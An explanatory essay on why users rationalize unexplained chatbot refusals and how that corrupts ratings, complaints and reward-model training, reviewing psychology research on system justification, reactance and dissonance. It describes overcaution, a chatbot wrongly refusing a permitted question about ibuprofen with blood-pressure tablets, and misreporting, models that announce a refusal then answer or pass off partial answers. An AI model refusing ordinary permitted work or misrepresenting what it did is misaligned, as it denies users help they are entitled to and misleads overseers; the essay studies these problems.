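# Why users rationalize AI refusals, and what this does to feedback

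## What counts as a refusal, a rationalization and a feedback signal

When an AI system refuses a request, the user often learns little or nothing about why. Some users may then come up with a reason themselves and decide the refusal was right. This is a form of rationalization, which means judging a decision more favourably after the fact because one has to live with it, and finding reasons to support that judgment. This matters to developers because they learn about their systems' mistakes partly from users' ratings, complaints and comparisons between answers, and a user who has come to see a mistaken refusal as right sees nothing to report. It is unclear how often this happens. Much of the evidence comes from research on other kinds of decisions, and people who rate chatbots mostly dislike refusals.

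Suppose a woman who takes a daily tablet for her blood pressure has a headache and asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen. It replies, "I can't help with that." Pharmacists answer this question all the time, and she saw nothing wrong with it before she asked, but now she decides it must have been unsafe to ask. She closes the window without pressing the thumbs-down button or complaining to anyone. In the developer's records, her visit looks much like one that went well.

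### Three kinds of refusal

A refusal is an AI system's decision not to do or grant what a person asked. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), which classifies refusals in chatbots' replies and training data, divides them into two main kinds. In "should not" cases, a rule or an ethical concern prevents the model from complying. In "cannot" cases, the model lacks something it needs, such as knowledge of events after its training data ends.

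The user may not be able to tell whether a model refused because of policy or because it lacked the knowledge to answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to find a certain person's phone number. The model should decline if the person is real and private, to protect their privacy, or if the person is fictional, because there is no number to find. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of matched questions like these and compared the internal activity of six language models. Moving from an answerable question to one that called for a refusal shifted that activity in a similar direction for both kinds of refusal (a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at its peak, where 1 means the same direction). Signals specific to one kind emerged mainly in the models' later layers. The models therefore carry information about why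 they are refusing, but a five-word reply conveys none of it. This matters to the woman with the headache because a policy refusal might be a hint that her question touches on something dangerous, while a refusal for lack of knowledge implies nothing about ibuprofen.

Denial of a service is a different sort of refusal: an automated system rejects a loan application, blocks a payment or takes down a post. The decision is a judgment of the person or her conduct, and she can't get round it by rewording a question. Such decisions are often opaque, in that the affected person can't see or check the actual reasons, and they may remain so even when she is given an explanation. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) describe an applicant called Steve whose loan application a complex model has rejected. A popular explanation tool, LIME, then builds a much simpler model that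 would also have rejected him, and uses it to produce an explanation, for instance that he would have got the loan with a higher income. For another applicant, the tool would build a different simple model and give a different explanation. Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalization of the decision, drawing on an old philosophical distinction between the reason that moved someone to act and a reason that would justify the act. The same distinction applies to the explanations users come up with themselves. "It must have been unsafe" could justify a refusal to discuss ibuprofen even if safety played no part in causing the refusal.

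A refusal is wrong if the system's own rules, correctly applied, would not have produced it. This test is narrow because it ignores whether the rules are good, but it gives a definite answer in many cases. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, models should by default give information on medical topics, stop short of definitive advice, and refer people to a professional where appropriate. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up, and the approved reply names the likely cause, lists some common triggers and explains when to see a doctor. By that standard, a general-purpose chatbot that won't discuss ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets has refused wrongly. But the same document lets businesses narrow what a chatbot will talk about, so a recipe app's assistant could properly decline the question. Signs that the user meant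 to harm herself would also change the right response. OpenAI has since revised the document, and reorganized it in October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the reorganized version similar to the previous one in philosophy and in practice.

### How current models refuse

The bare "I can't help with that" comes from an older style of training, which taught models either to comply in full or to refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how brittle this was, using two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request but flatly refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. A user who saw only the refusal would have been wrong to conclude that the information itself was off limits.

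Their replacement, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, trains the model to choose between answering directly, giving a "safe-completion" (general guidance without operational detail), and declining with a brief reason and some alternatives.

Other developers' models have also moved away from refusing without a reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts each. In 77% of cases the model returned a message that did not do what the prompt asked. Of those messages, 70% appealed to ethics or harm, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% claimed inability. Three older models (GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1) refused mostly without a reason. The woman's experience is therefore more typical of a chatbot from 2024 than of one from 2026, though the paper tested harmful requests and hers was harmless. Unexplained refusals still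 occur. In another 2% of cases a safety filter blocked the request before the model could reply. And when a business has told a chatbot to keep its instructions confidential, OpenAI's rules call for refusals that reveal nothing about them.

Partial answers are harder to spot. Li and colleagues counted 4% of responses as partial compliance, and they note that what a model claims to do often differs from what it does. It may announce a refusal and then answer, or announce an answer and then refuse. Suppose the chatbot had given the woman three pleasant paragraphs on what ibuprofen does and why people take blood-pressure tablets, without mentioning that it was leaving out how the two interact. She would probably have rated this as an answer, and she couldn't have rationalized or resented a refusal she didn't know about. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave,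 rules this out. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should be open about not helping and should not pass off a weaker answer as its best. The same passage allows Claude to keep its reasons to itself, so it may still refuse without explanation if it makes the refusal clear.

### Five states behind an approving response

If the woman leaves a favourable rating, at least five different states of mind could explain it.

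| State | What she thinks |
|---|---|
| Real agreement | She knows why a chatbot might leave this question to a pharmacist, and she agrees. |
| Reasonable inference | She doesn't know the reason, but this chatbot usually answers questions about medicines, so she takes the refusal as a sign of danger. |
| Motivated rationalization | She saw nothing wrong with the question until she got no answer, and it is more comfortable to believe that she shouldn't have had one. |
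| Resignation | She thinks the refusal is silly and expects that saying so would change nothing. |
| Politeness | She found the reply useless, but it was courteous and she doesn't like giving bad marks. |

Only motivated rationalization is a fault in the user's reasoning, and even then she may reach the right conclusion by luck. Resigned and polite users have judged the refusal well, but their ratings don't reflect what they think.

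Reasonable inference is a difficult case. People often do well to trust things they don't understand. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which we have good grounds to rely on because of trials and regulators, even though nobody fully knows how it relieves pain. How far a refusal deserves similar trust depends on how often the chatbot refuses harmless questions. Suppose people ask it about 1,000 combinations of medicines, of which 100 are dangerous, and it refuses 60 of those 100. If it also refuses 5% of the 900 harmless questions, that adds 45 refusals, so the chance that a given refusal concerns a dangerous combination is 60 in 105, or 57%. If it refuses 30% of the harmless questions, the chance falls to 60 in 330, or 18%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds generally. The woman's inference is sensible in the first case but poor in the second, and she has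 no good way of knowing which case she is in.

If the user approves of a refusal because the chatbot refused, her rating repeats the system's own verdict to the developer, who may take it for independent confirmation. Her inference can be sensible if the chatbot has a good track record, but the rating is still worthless as a check on the refusal. If she has no track record to go on and accepts the refusal simply because a computer produced it, she is showing deference, which means accepting a decision because of who or what made it, without judging its merits.

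A single rating can't separate inference from rationalization, but an experiment could in principle. If people are drawing an inference, telling them how often the chatbot wrongly refuses should change their minds. Telling them they can easily get the answer somewhere else should make no difference to an inference, but it should weaken a rationalization, because they no longer have to live with the refusal.

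### Feedback channels and reward models

The people who run AI systems learn about refusals in several ways. Users press thumbs up or thumbs down on a single reply, and some answer surveys about the whole service. People who feel wronged can complain, or appeal if there is a procedure for it. Staff may review decisions before or after they take effect and override the bad ones. Developers also ask reviewers, who are often paid, to compare two responses to the same prompt. Each comparison produces a preference label, which records the response the reviewer judged better.

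A reviewer who compares two responses has to give a verdict, even if it is a tie, but a user can choose not to complain. In complaint data, a user who accepted a wrong refusal therefore looks the same as one who had nothing to complain about. Complaints, appeals and reviewers' overrides are all oversight signals, meaning that they help the people responsible for a system notice its mistakes.

Preference labels have a more direct effect, because developers can use them to train the model itself. Having a person judge every response during training would be far too slow, so developers first train a stand-in called a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Training adjusts the reward model on a large number of preference labels until it usually gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. The chatbot then generates responses, the reward model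 scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labels. A label records which response a reviewer chose but not why. If reviewers favour a needless refusal because it strikes them as responsible, the reward model learns to score needless refusals highly.

Reviewers often can't tell whether a refusal follows the rules, because they haven't read them. They can only judge whether it seems sensible. When Yuan and colleagues tested their new method, three to five people compared each pair of responses, on 2,000 prompts, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. This suited the researchers' aim of getting an outside view of safety, and they used the comparisons to evaluate the models, not to train them.

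### Four links from refusal to record

For users' rationalizations to do damage through feedback, four things have to happen in turn, and each can fail.

1. **An unexplained refusal prompts a reason.** The woman might instead shrug, reword the question or ask another chatbot.
2. **The reason raises her approval.** "It must be unsafe" does this. "They're afraid of lawsuits" probably doesn't. People may also show reactance, which means resisting a restriction and valuing the forbidden thing more because it was forbidden. This produces the opposite distortion, in which users mark down refusals that were correct.
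3. **The approval goes on record, or she withholds a complaint.** Approval that never turns into a rating, and that displaces no complaint, leaves the developer's information as it was.
4. **The record changes the system or hides its errors.** Developers have other sources. In the training scheme that Yuan and colleagues describe, each response earns a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the two multiplied together. The safety score measures how well the response keeps to the written policy, so it does not depend on whether a user approved. A bare refusal can be perfectly safe and still earn almost nothing if its helpfulness score is near zero. That protection holds only as long as whatever produces the helpfulness score recognizes a useless reply as useless.

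## When people justify a restriction and when they resist it

Social psychologists have found two opposing reactions when someone takes away an option people had. In some studies, people talk themselves into accepting a restriction they have to live with, while in others they resent it and want the forbidden thing more. The woman with the headache might decide that her question was unsafe, or she might become more determined to get an answer and think less of the chatbot. Experiments published in 2012 suggest that people react both ways, depending on whether the restriction seems final.

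### Treating what is as what ought to be

Jost and Banaji (1994) introduced system justification theory in *The role of stereotyping in system-justification and the production of false consciousness* to explain why members of disadvantaged groups often hold negative stereotypes of themselves. Earlier theories held that people use stereotypes to defend their own position or their group's, which doesn't explain why anyone would accept a stereotype that disparages her. Jost and Banaji proposed that people also justify the social system as a whole. They defined system justification as the psychological process that makes existing social arrangements seem legitimate, even when this harms a person's own interests or those of her group. They used the term "false consciousness" for beliefs that go against a person's interests and so help to keep her at a disadvantage. One of their examples is taking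 comfort in the belief that one's sufferings are deserved.

In 1994 they attributed such beliefs to the way people process information in a society with a dominant ideology, not to individual motives. Later versions of the theory add a motive. In *A quarter century of system justification theory*, Jost (2019) holds that people want, to varying degrees, to defend the systems they live under because doing so eases feelings of uncertainty, threat and social discord. He acknowledges that he and his colleagues did not test for this motive directly until several years after proposing the theory.

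Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people rationalize an event before it happens. Just before the 2000 US presidential election, they surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans. They varied how likely each candidate seemed to win, then asked how desirable each victory would be. Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate as more desirable when his chances looked better, even if he belonged to the other party. They showed both "sour grapes", devaluing something they wanted but were now unlikely to get, and "sweet lemons", warming to something unwanted that was probably coming. These shifts appeared only among people with a stake in the result.

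In 2009, Aaron Kay and others published experiments on how people move from "this is how things are" to "this is how things should be". Jost describes one in which some participants read that Canadian society was deteriorating and others read that it was functioning well. Those who read about decline were more likely to judge the existing representation of women in politics as desirable. Day and Fiske (2017) cite the same work for a similar finding about the large number of rich politicians. Seeing the status quo as desirable is what separates justification from resignation. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?*, Kay explains that people who justify the status quo also come to see it as what should be. A user who justifies a refusal in this sense thinks that chatbots ought to refuse questions like hers.

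Jost reports that people justify a system more when someone criticizes it, when they believe it has existed for a long time, when they see no escape from it, and when they feel dependent on it or powerless. In one study he cites, people who felt more dependent on the police, the government or educational authorities also trusted and deferred to them more. AI systems differ a good deal in how much people depend on them and how easily people can avoid them. A person whose rent depends on an automated benefits decision has far less choice than someone asking a chatbot about a headache pill.

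### Wanting what one can't have

The psychologist Jack Brehm published the theory of reactance in 1966 and saw the reaction as an effort to restore a threatened freedom. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) describes one of his early experiments, in which participants expected to choose a record as a gift. Some of them then learned that they couldn't have a particular record, and they rated that record as much more desirable. *Rebels for a reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) gives an example from outside the laboratory. When US states raised the legal drinking age, drinking increased among the people the change was aimed at.

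Researchers have had trouble measuring reactance, and mostly infer it from people's anger and counterarguments. Schumpe and Leander note that two reviews of more than 50 years of work still called for an explanation of why it happens. Brehm's own later theory of effort offers one. It predicts that people put the most energy into a goal that matters to them and is hard but achievable, and little into one that is easy or impossible. On this account, people should push hardest against a barrier they think they can overcome, and reactance should fade once there is nothing left to try.

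### Speed limits and phone bans

Laurin and colleagues noticed that the two traditions had studied different situations. Most studies of rationalization concerned things that had already happened or certainly would. In studies of reactance, people could usually get around the restriction. For example, anyone who missed the record in Brehm's experiment could buy it in a shop. The researchers proposed that whether people rationalize a restriction or resist it depends on how absolute it is. An absolute restriction is complete, certain and permanent, while others may be partial, temporary, hard to enforce, still awaiting approval or open to repeal. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin explains that fighting something one can't change is wasted effort, but if there is a chance of winning, wanting the thing more motivates people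 to fight.

Their first experiment had 76 undergraduate participants. All read that, according to experts, lower city speed limits would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they would support the lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them, and the researchers combined the two answers into one score.

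Students who thought the law was certain were more favourable than the control group (a standardized effect of 0.26, p = .04). Those who thought it was probable were less favourable (−0.18, p = .06). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect, and psychologists usually require a value below .05. With only about 25 students per group, the evidence for rationalization just met that standard and the evidence for reactance just missed it.

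The results were clearer among students who drove a lot, with estimated effects of 0.41 for the certain law and −0.40 for the uncertain one (both p = .02). Neither effect appeared among those who rarely drove. The researchers had predicted this, arguing that people have no reason to defend a freedom they don't use or to reconcile themselves to losing it.

One could explain these results without rationalization. Students may infer a law's merits from what they read about its chances of passing. A student who reads that a law is certain to pass may conclude that nobody opposed it and that it is therefore a good law, while one who reads about a coming vote may conclude that it is controversial. To test for this, Laurin and colleagues designed a second experiment, in which 258 US residents read about using a phone while driving. Half of the participants read about a ban in the United States and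 half about one in India. Within each half, some read that the ban was certain, some that there was a quite small chance of officials voting it down, and some that this chance was reasonable. A control group read only about the dangers of using a phone while driving. Everyone then rated how important it was to them to use a phone while driving and how much it would bother them to be unable to.

Participants reacted differently to a ban at home than to one in India, which would be unlikely if they were only drawing inferences about the merits of a ban. When the ban was certain, those who read about home cared less about phoning while driving than those who read about India (p < .001). When it was uncertain, those who read about home cared more (p = .005 where the ban was very likely, p = .004 where it was somewhat likely). In the control groups, the country made no difference. Views also did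 not differ between the two levels of uncertainty, so even a small chance that the ban would not take effect was enough to produce reactance. The paper gives no standardized effect size for this experiment, but its main statistical test implies that the combination of country and certainty accounted for about 9% of the variation in attitudes, once other effects are set aside.

The comparisons with the American control group are weaker. The reported p-values are .02 for the certain ban, .04 for the very likely ban and .001 for the somewhat likely one. But the paper lists three degrees of freedom for each of these tests, and a comparison between two groups has only one. Degrees of freedom affect how a test statistic converts into a p-value, so if the test statistics are correct and the degrees of freedom are wrong, the three p-values become roughly .06, .10 and .02. The p-values for the differences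 between the United States and India would all remain below .05.

Inference could also partly explain the result in the Indian condition, since an American might reasonably think that a ban passed by her own government tells her more about her own roads than a ban passed in India. The difference between frequent and infrequent drivers is harder to explain by inference, because learning that a law is sensible should also persuade people who rarely drive.

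People rationalized differently in the two experiments. In the first they came to see the rule more favourably, and in the second they placed less value on what it took away. This difference matters to AI developers because it can affect the feedback they get. The woman with the headache may leave a favourable rating if she decides that the chatbot was right to refuse, but if she decides that the headache was minor, she has no reason to complain or to praise the refusal.

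Laurin and colleagues add that some restrictions may be too sudden or too abhorrent for anyone to rationalize, however final they are. Their example is a government that takes over arranging all marriages. They also suspect that people respond to how final a restriction seems to them, which may differ from how final it is.

Direct replications of either experiment are hard to find. UBC Magic Lab's *Rationalization*, a list of publications from Laurin's laboratory, includes related papers from 2010 and 2013 on restricted emigration and restrictive policies, but Laurin and Kay co-wrote both.

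### When an expected change takes effect

Participants in the 2012 study only read about laws. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, studied real changes, comparing people's views just before and just after each one took effect. If people rationalize what they are stuck with, approval should rise when a change takes effect, even though everyone already knew it was coming.

The first study concerned San Francisco's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents before the ban and 50 others in the following week, and the later group viewed the ban more favourably. This evidence is weak because the samples were small and the two groups, recruited through Facebook, may have differed from the start.

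The second study was better designed. In 2015, shortly before Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, Laurin asked smokers in the province how much of their smoking they did in those places. She questioned 127 of them again two days before the ban and 121 two days after it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, those questioned before the ban described their earlier habits much as they had the first time, but those questioned after it said they had smoked less in those places than they had originally reported. The second group seemed to be playing down how much the ban affected them.

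In the third study, the only preregistered one, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans about Donald Trump in early December 2016, in mid-January 2017 and in the three days after his inauguration. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many participants had become more positive about him as had become more negative. This was also true of people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony and of those who said they had learned nothing new about him. Laurin attributes the shift to what she calls psychological realness, the sense that a situation is now part of one's life. Participants' ratings of how real the presidency felt rose along with their approval.

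This study is the most convincing of the three because it followed the same people over time. Its check for new information is weaker because it relies on people knowing what influenced them, and a week of coverage might have changed their view of Trump without their noticing. The effect also varies by issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* points out that support for abortion rights grew in the year after the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, while the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage changed opinion less.

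People can also approve of something more than they did before and still disapprove of it overall. Many of the participants who warmed to Trump still disliked him. Similarly, if a user is angry about a refusal and rationalizing it leaves her merely annoyed, she may press thumbs down either way, and the developer would not see the change. A yes-or-no rating changes only when the user switches between approval and disapproval, although a milder mood may also make her less likely to rate the response at all.

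### The failed replication in dissonance research

Research on rationalization draws heavily on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger set out in 1957. According to the theory, holding two inconsistent thoughts is unpleasant, and people relieve the discomfort by changing one of them. Researchers have often tested it by getting people to argue for something they oppose, such as asking students to write an essay in favour of higher tuition fees. A student who had no choice can tell herself that the experimenter made her do it, but one who freely agreed has no such excuse, so she should feel more dissonance and shift her opinion further towards what she wrote.

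*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a much larger scale than any earlier study. Its model was a 1983 experiment with only ten people in each group, which found a very large effect of 2.40 standard deviations. This time, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 participants. One group was reminded that they were free to refuse, then wrote arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually a rise in tuition fees. Another group was simply told to write them. A third group was free to refuse but had a neutral task, suggesting other topics for the university to look into.

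Students who received the reminder felt freer to decline (6.50 against 4.44 on a nine-point scale), but it made no difference to their opinions. The gap between the free and the instructed group was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. Arguing for the policy did change their opinions. Students who argued for it by choice ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to it than those given the neutral task, and students who wrote on instruction moved about as far.

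The researchers suggest that inconsistency alone may be enough to create dissonance, whether or not people feel free to choose, which would bring the theory closer to Festinger's original version. Students who argued against their own views did report more discomfort and conflict. But among those who did so by choice, the ones who felt worse were less favourable to the policy, the opposite of what the theory would predict. Another possibility is self-persuasion, in which people spend a few minutes thinking up reasons for a position and find some of them convincing.

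*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) responds to psychologists who disputed the result. Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that even the instructed students felt moderately free, so the study never really compared choice with its absence. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data in *From the illusion of choice to actual control* and found that students who had felt freer while arguing for the policy changed their attitudes more. Sleegers and colleagues reply that nine earlier studies had reported even higher feelings of freedom in their no-choice groups, and the researchers had still taken the results as support for the theory. The link that Pauer and colleagues found is a correlation, and it could arise because people with strong opinions both felt less free and changed their minds less. Sleegers and colleagues think the most popular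 test of dissonance theory is unreliable, but not that they have refuted the theory.

They also examined 104 earlier studies that used the essay method. The average group had about 17 people, and none of the studies was preregistered. A researcher comparing two groups needs 86 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size in social psychology. The experiments on speed limits and phone bans also fell short of that number, with about 25 and 32 people per group. A simple comparison between two groups of 25 would detect an effect of typical size only about a third of the time. Significant results from studies that small tend to exaggerate the size of the effect.

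The failure to find an effect of choice matters less for refusals, because nobody chooses to be refused. If people changed their attitudes only to justify what they had freely done, dissonance would explain little about a woman who was simply told no. The effect the study did find is closer to her situation. If thinking up arguments for a policy makes people like it more, then thinking up a reason for a refusal might do the same, even for someone who has no need to feel better about it. But the students wrote for several minutes on instruction, while the woman had one passing thought that nobody had asked her for, so an effect that was small for them could be negligible for her.

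### Motive or habit

Critics of system justification theory mostly accept that people hold beliefs that support the status quo, but question whether a desire to justify it is the cause. Jost lists Owuamalam, Rubin and Spears among several authors who doubt the motive, and describes the alternative as passive social learning, in which people may think the system is fair simply because they grew up hearing that it is. Mitchell and Tetlock, in *Disentangling Reasons and Rationalizations*, studied the question using judgements of imaginary societies. They argue that people's ideas about fairness can independently influence their policy views and are not mere by-products of a need to defend the status quo.

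Another possibility is that people habitually explain things in ways that happen to favour whatever exists. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes research in which children and adults learned about inequalities between groups in invented societies. They tended to assume that the richer group was richer because of something about its members, and adults who assumed this were more likely to think the inequality fair. The participants had no place in these societies, so they had little reason to seek comfort in justifying the inequality. When the researchers gave children an explanation based on circumstances, the children were much less likely to see the inequality as fair.

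Jost considers the evidence for a motive strong. He cites at least 38 experiments, published between 2005 and 2017, in which criticism of a system or a threat to it made people defend it more. He also points to studies in which people processed information selectively to reach conclusions that favoured the system, and put effort into maintaining its legitimacy. Critics object that people often find the status quo unfair. Jost replies that the theory allows for this, since the strength of any motive varies with the person and the situation. Passive learning doesn't easily explain why a threat would strengthen a belief. But a count of published experiments doesn't show how good they were, and it leaves out any that found nothing and went unpublished.

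The phone-ban experiment fits a motive better than a habit, because a habit of explanation should have led people to justify a ban in India too. The two accounts make different predictions about AI refusals. If the cause is a motive, users should mostly justify refusals that leave them worse off and that they can't get around. If it is a habit, they should also justify refusals that don't leave them worse off, and even refusals they see a stranger receive. The experiment with the children suggests a remedy if the cause is habit. A user who learned that the chatbot refused because of an overcautious filter would have less reason to assume that something was wrong with her question.

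### Refusals with a way round and refusals without one

The experiments by Laurin and colleagues were about laws, and her field studies were about two bans and a president. None of them involved an AI system refusing a request, so any conclusion about AI drawn from them is a prediction.

Few refusals by a chatbot are final. The user can reword the request, try again in a new conversation or ask a rival company's model. Even a small change in wording can be enough. OpenAI's o3 model refused the request about pyrotechnics in one wording and answered it in another. If finality works as Laurin and colleagues propose, such refusals should provoke resistance, and users would want the answer more, keep trying and rate the chatbot poorly. People who rate chatbots do mostly dislike refusals, which fits this prediction, but disappointment at getting no answer could also explain their dislike.

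Rationalization should be more common when an automated system stops a person's benefit payments and she can't appeal or turn to another agency, or when the only platform she can use for her trade permanently closes her account. Because she can change only her own view of the decision, she may come to think that the rules are fair or that she didn't deserve the money. A loan refusal is an intermediate case, because other lenders exist but may all reject her for similar reasons. If this prediction is right, those responsible for AI systems will hear loud complaints about refusals that people can get around, and too little about mistakes that leave people with no alternative.

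This prediction is uncertain, partly because users differ in how final they think a refusal is. "I can't help with that" doesn't tell the woman with the headache whether another wording would work, and if she has never tried rewording a request, the refusal may seem as final to her as a law. An experienced user would see the same reply as an obstacle to get around. Official decisions, conversely, can seem open to change. In the phone-ban experiment, a small chance that officials would vote the ban down was enough to produce reactance, so an appeal procedure that rarely succeeds might still keep people from accepting a denial, provided they believe the appeal could work.

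Laurin and colleagues count a restriction as less than absolute if it is partial or hard to enforce, but in both of their experiments the only uncertainty was whether a law would pass. No participant faced a rule that was already in force but could be worked around, which is the situation chatbot users are usually in.

Access to a rival model makes a refusal less final, which should increase resistance. But it also gives the user another way to reach the same goal, which Schumpe and Leander argue reduces reactance. In one experiment they describe, people with a taste for excitement became less willing to support political violence once they had a peaceful but exciting way to advance their cause. A user who quickly gets her answer from another chatbot may feel neither reactance nor any need to rationalize. Resistance may therefore be strongest when an alternative exists but takes some effort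 to reach. A refusal that offers useful alternatives, as OpenAI intended for GPT-5, should provoke less resistance than one that offers none.

People's reactions also depend on how much the restriction matters to them. Students who rarely drove neither justified nor resisted a lower speed limit, and many requests to chatbots matter about as little to the people who make them. Someone who is refused a rude limerick may forget about it within a minute.

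Researchers could test the prediction by adapting the phone-ban experiment. They would give participants the same unexplained refusal, telling some that it was final and others that they could try again. Another group would judge the refusal as something that had happened to someone else, as the Americans who read about the ban in India did. If finality raised approval only among people whose own request had failed, that would point to rationalization. If it raised approval equally among those judging someone else's refusal, people would more likely be treating a firm refusal as a sign of a good reason.

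## How people supply a reason the system did not give

The chatbot gave the woman with the headache no reason for refusing, so she has to think of one before she can decide that it was right to refuse. Researchers have studied how people do this when software produces random results or gives meaningless explanations, and when their social media posts disappear. People often find reasons easily, but the reasons don't always favour the system.

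### From a gap to a guess

The woman's thinking might go through four steps. She notices that the reply contains no explanation. She assumes that the chatbot generally knows what it is doing. She looks for a reason for the refusal, and she stops at the first plausible one, that ibuprofen must be dangerous with her tablets. The evidence for these steps comes from separate studies, none of which followed a person through all four.

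*Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) summarizes what cognitive scientists know about gaps in understanding. People who notice a gap may fill it with new information, leave it to someone else to understand, or decide that it doesn't matter. They stop when they feel they understand well enough for their purposes. Because people tend to overestimate how well they understand things (the illusion of explanatory depth), they may stop long before they reach the real cause. If the woman decides the gap doesn't matter, she moves on. If she tells herself that the chatbot must have its reasons, she is deferring to it. She supplies a reason of her own only if she tries to fill the gap, and she can draw only on what she already believes about medicines and chatbots.

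People may assume that an AI system is competent even when told otherwise. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes an experiment in which people did a letter-recognition task once alone and once supposedly with an AI's help. They did better when they thought they had help, even if they had heard that the AI was unreliable. But the experiment measured performance, and someone can expect an AI to help without thinking that its refusals are right.

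The kind of reason a person looks for also matters. Schmude and colleagues describe three kinds, using the example of a buzzing alarm clock. A person can explain the buzzing by the circuit that closed, by the clock being designed to go off at the set time, or by the owner's wish to have enough time before work. The woman could likewise think that the word "ibuprofen" had tripped a filter, that the chatbot was designed to hold back dangerous information, or that the company feared lawsuits. The explanation from design is the most favourable to the chatbot, because a person who gives it assumes that the chatbot is working as intended.

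### A mood meter that measured nothing

*Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2017) studied how people make sense of output that has no reason behind it. Participants wrote about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge moved, captioned as an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative their writing was. The gauge actually moved at random after each word of more than four letters, with a slight bias that made it drift slowly up or down. Because words like "the" and "of" did not move it, it seemed to respond only to informative words.

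The study had only 12 participants. Four were contacts of the researchers, who revised the system after each one tried it, and the other eight were volunteers from Reddit. The median rating of the gauge's accuracy was 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, or "slightly accurate". Nearly twice as many people rated it accurate as inaccurate, which would be about seven people against four.

Springer and colleagues identified two ways participants came to trust the gauge. Some tested it by typing words and watching what happened. One wrote that the gauge rose at the word "father", "obviously thinking family = nice". These tests could easily have revealed that the gauge was random, but participants tended to notice the movements that fitted and explain away those that didn't. One of them wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with." Three others seemed to believe that the algorithm could see past their words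 to how they really felt. One of these got a reading much gloomier than the writing justified, and remarked that the week had been emotionally hard.

The ratings are weak evidence, because the study had no comparison group that used a working algorithm or a gauge that nobody had described as intelligent. Chance could also have produced many of the favourable ratings. If the gauge was equally likely to drift up or down, it would have ended up on the right side for about half of the people who had a clear mood, giving them some grounds for calling it accurate. The participants' excuses are more informative, because people made them when the gauge was visibly wrong. Springer and colleagues also point to an earlier study of a program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. Its users hesitated to correct its descriptions of them even when they disagreed.

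The participant who said they hadn't given the gauge "enough to work with" took the blame for the system's error, as the woman does when she decides she shouldn't have asked. But the gauge's users weren't refused anything and had little to feel better about, so their excuses look more like a habit of making sense of things than a way of coping with a loss. People even give reasons for choices they never made, so an explanation that comes easily is poor evidence that the person has found the cause.

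### The photocopier study

A system can also give the user an empty explanation, which is phrased as a reason but contains no information about the decision, such as "I can't help with that because it isn't something I can help with." If people are satisfied by anything that resembles a reason, an empty explanation could keep them from looking for a real one.

The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). At a university library in New York, an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") and others a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more. The table shows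 how many people agreed.

| Request | Small favour | Big favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Empty reason | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Real reason | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script when asked for a small favour, agreeing if they are given any reason at all. When the favour takes more effort, they pay attention to the reason itself.

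The famous part of this result depends on a difference of five people, 14 versus 9. An exact test on those two groups alone gives a p-value of about .08, although the study's planned comparison of both groups that heard a reason with the group that heard none fell below .05. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypotheses. The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the figures in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). Across small and big favours, agreement rose from 37.5% with no reason to 50% with the empty reason, a difference of 12.5 percentage points. The standard error, which indicates how much an estimate would typically vary by chance, was about 11 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. Gelman thinks the study is too noisy to be useful.

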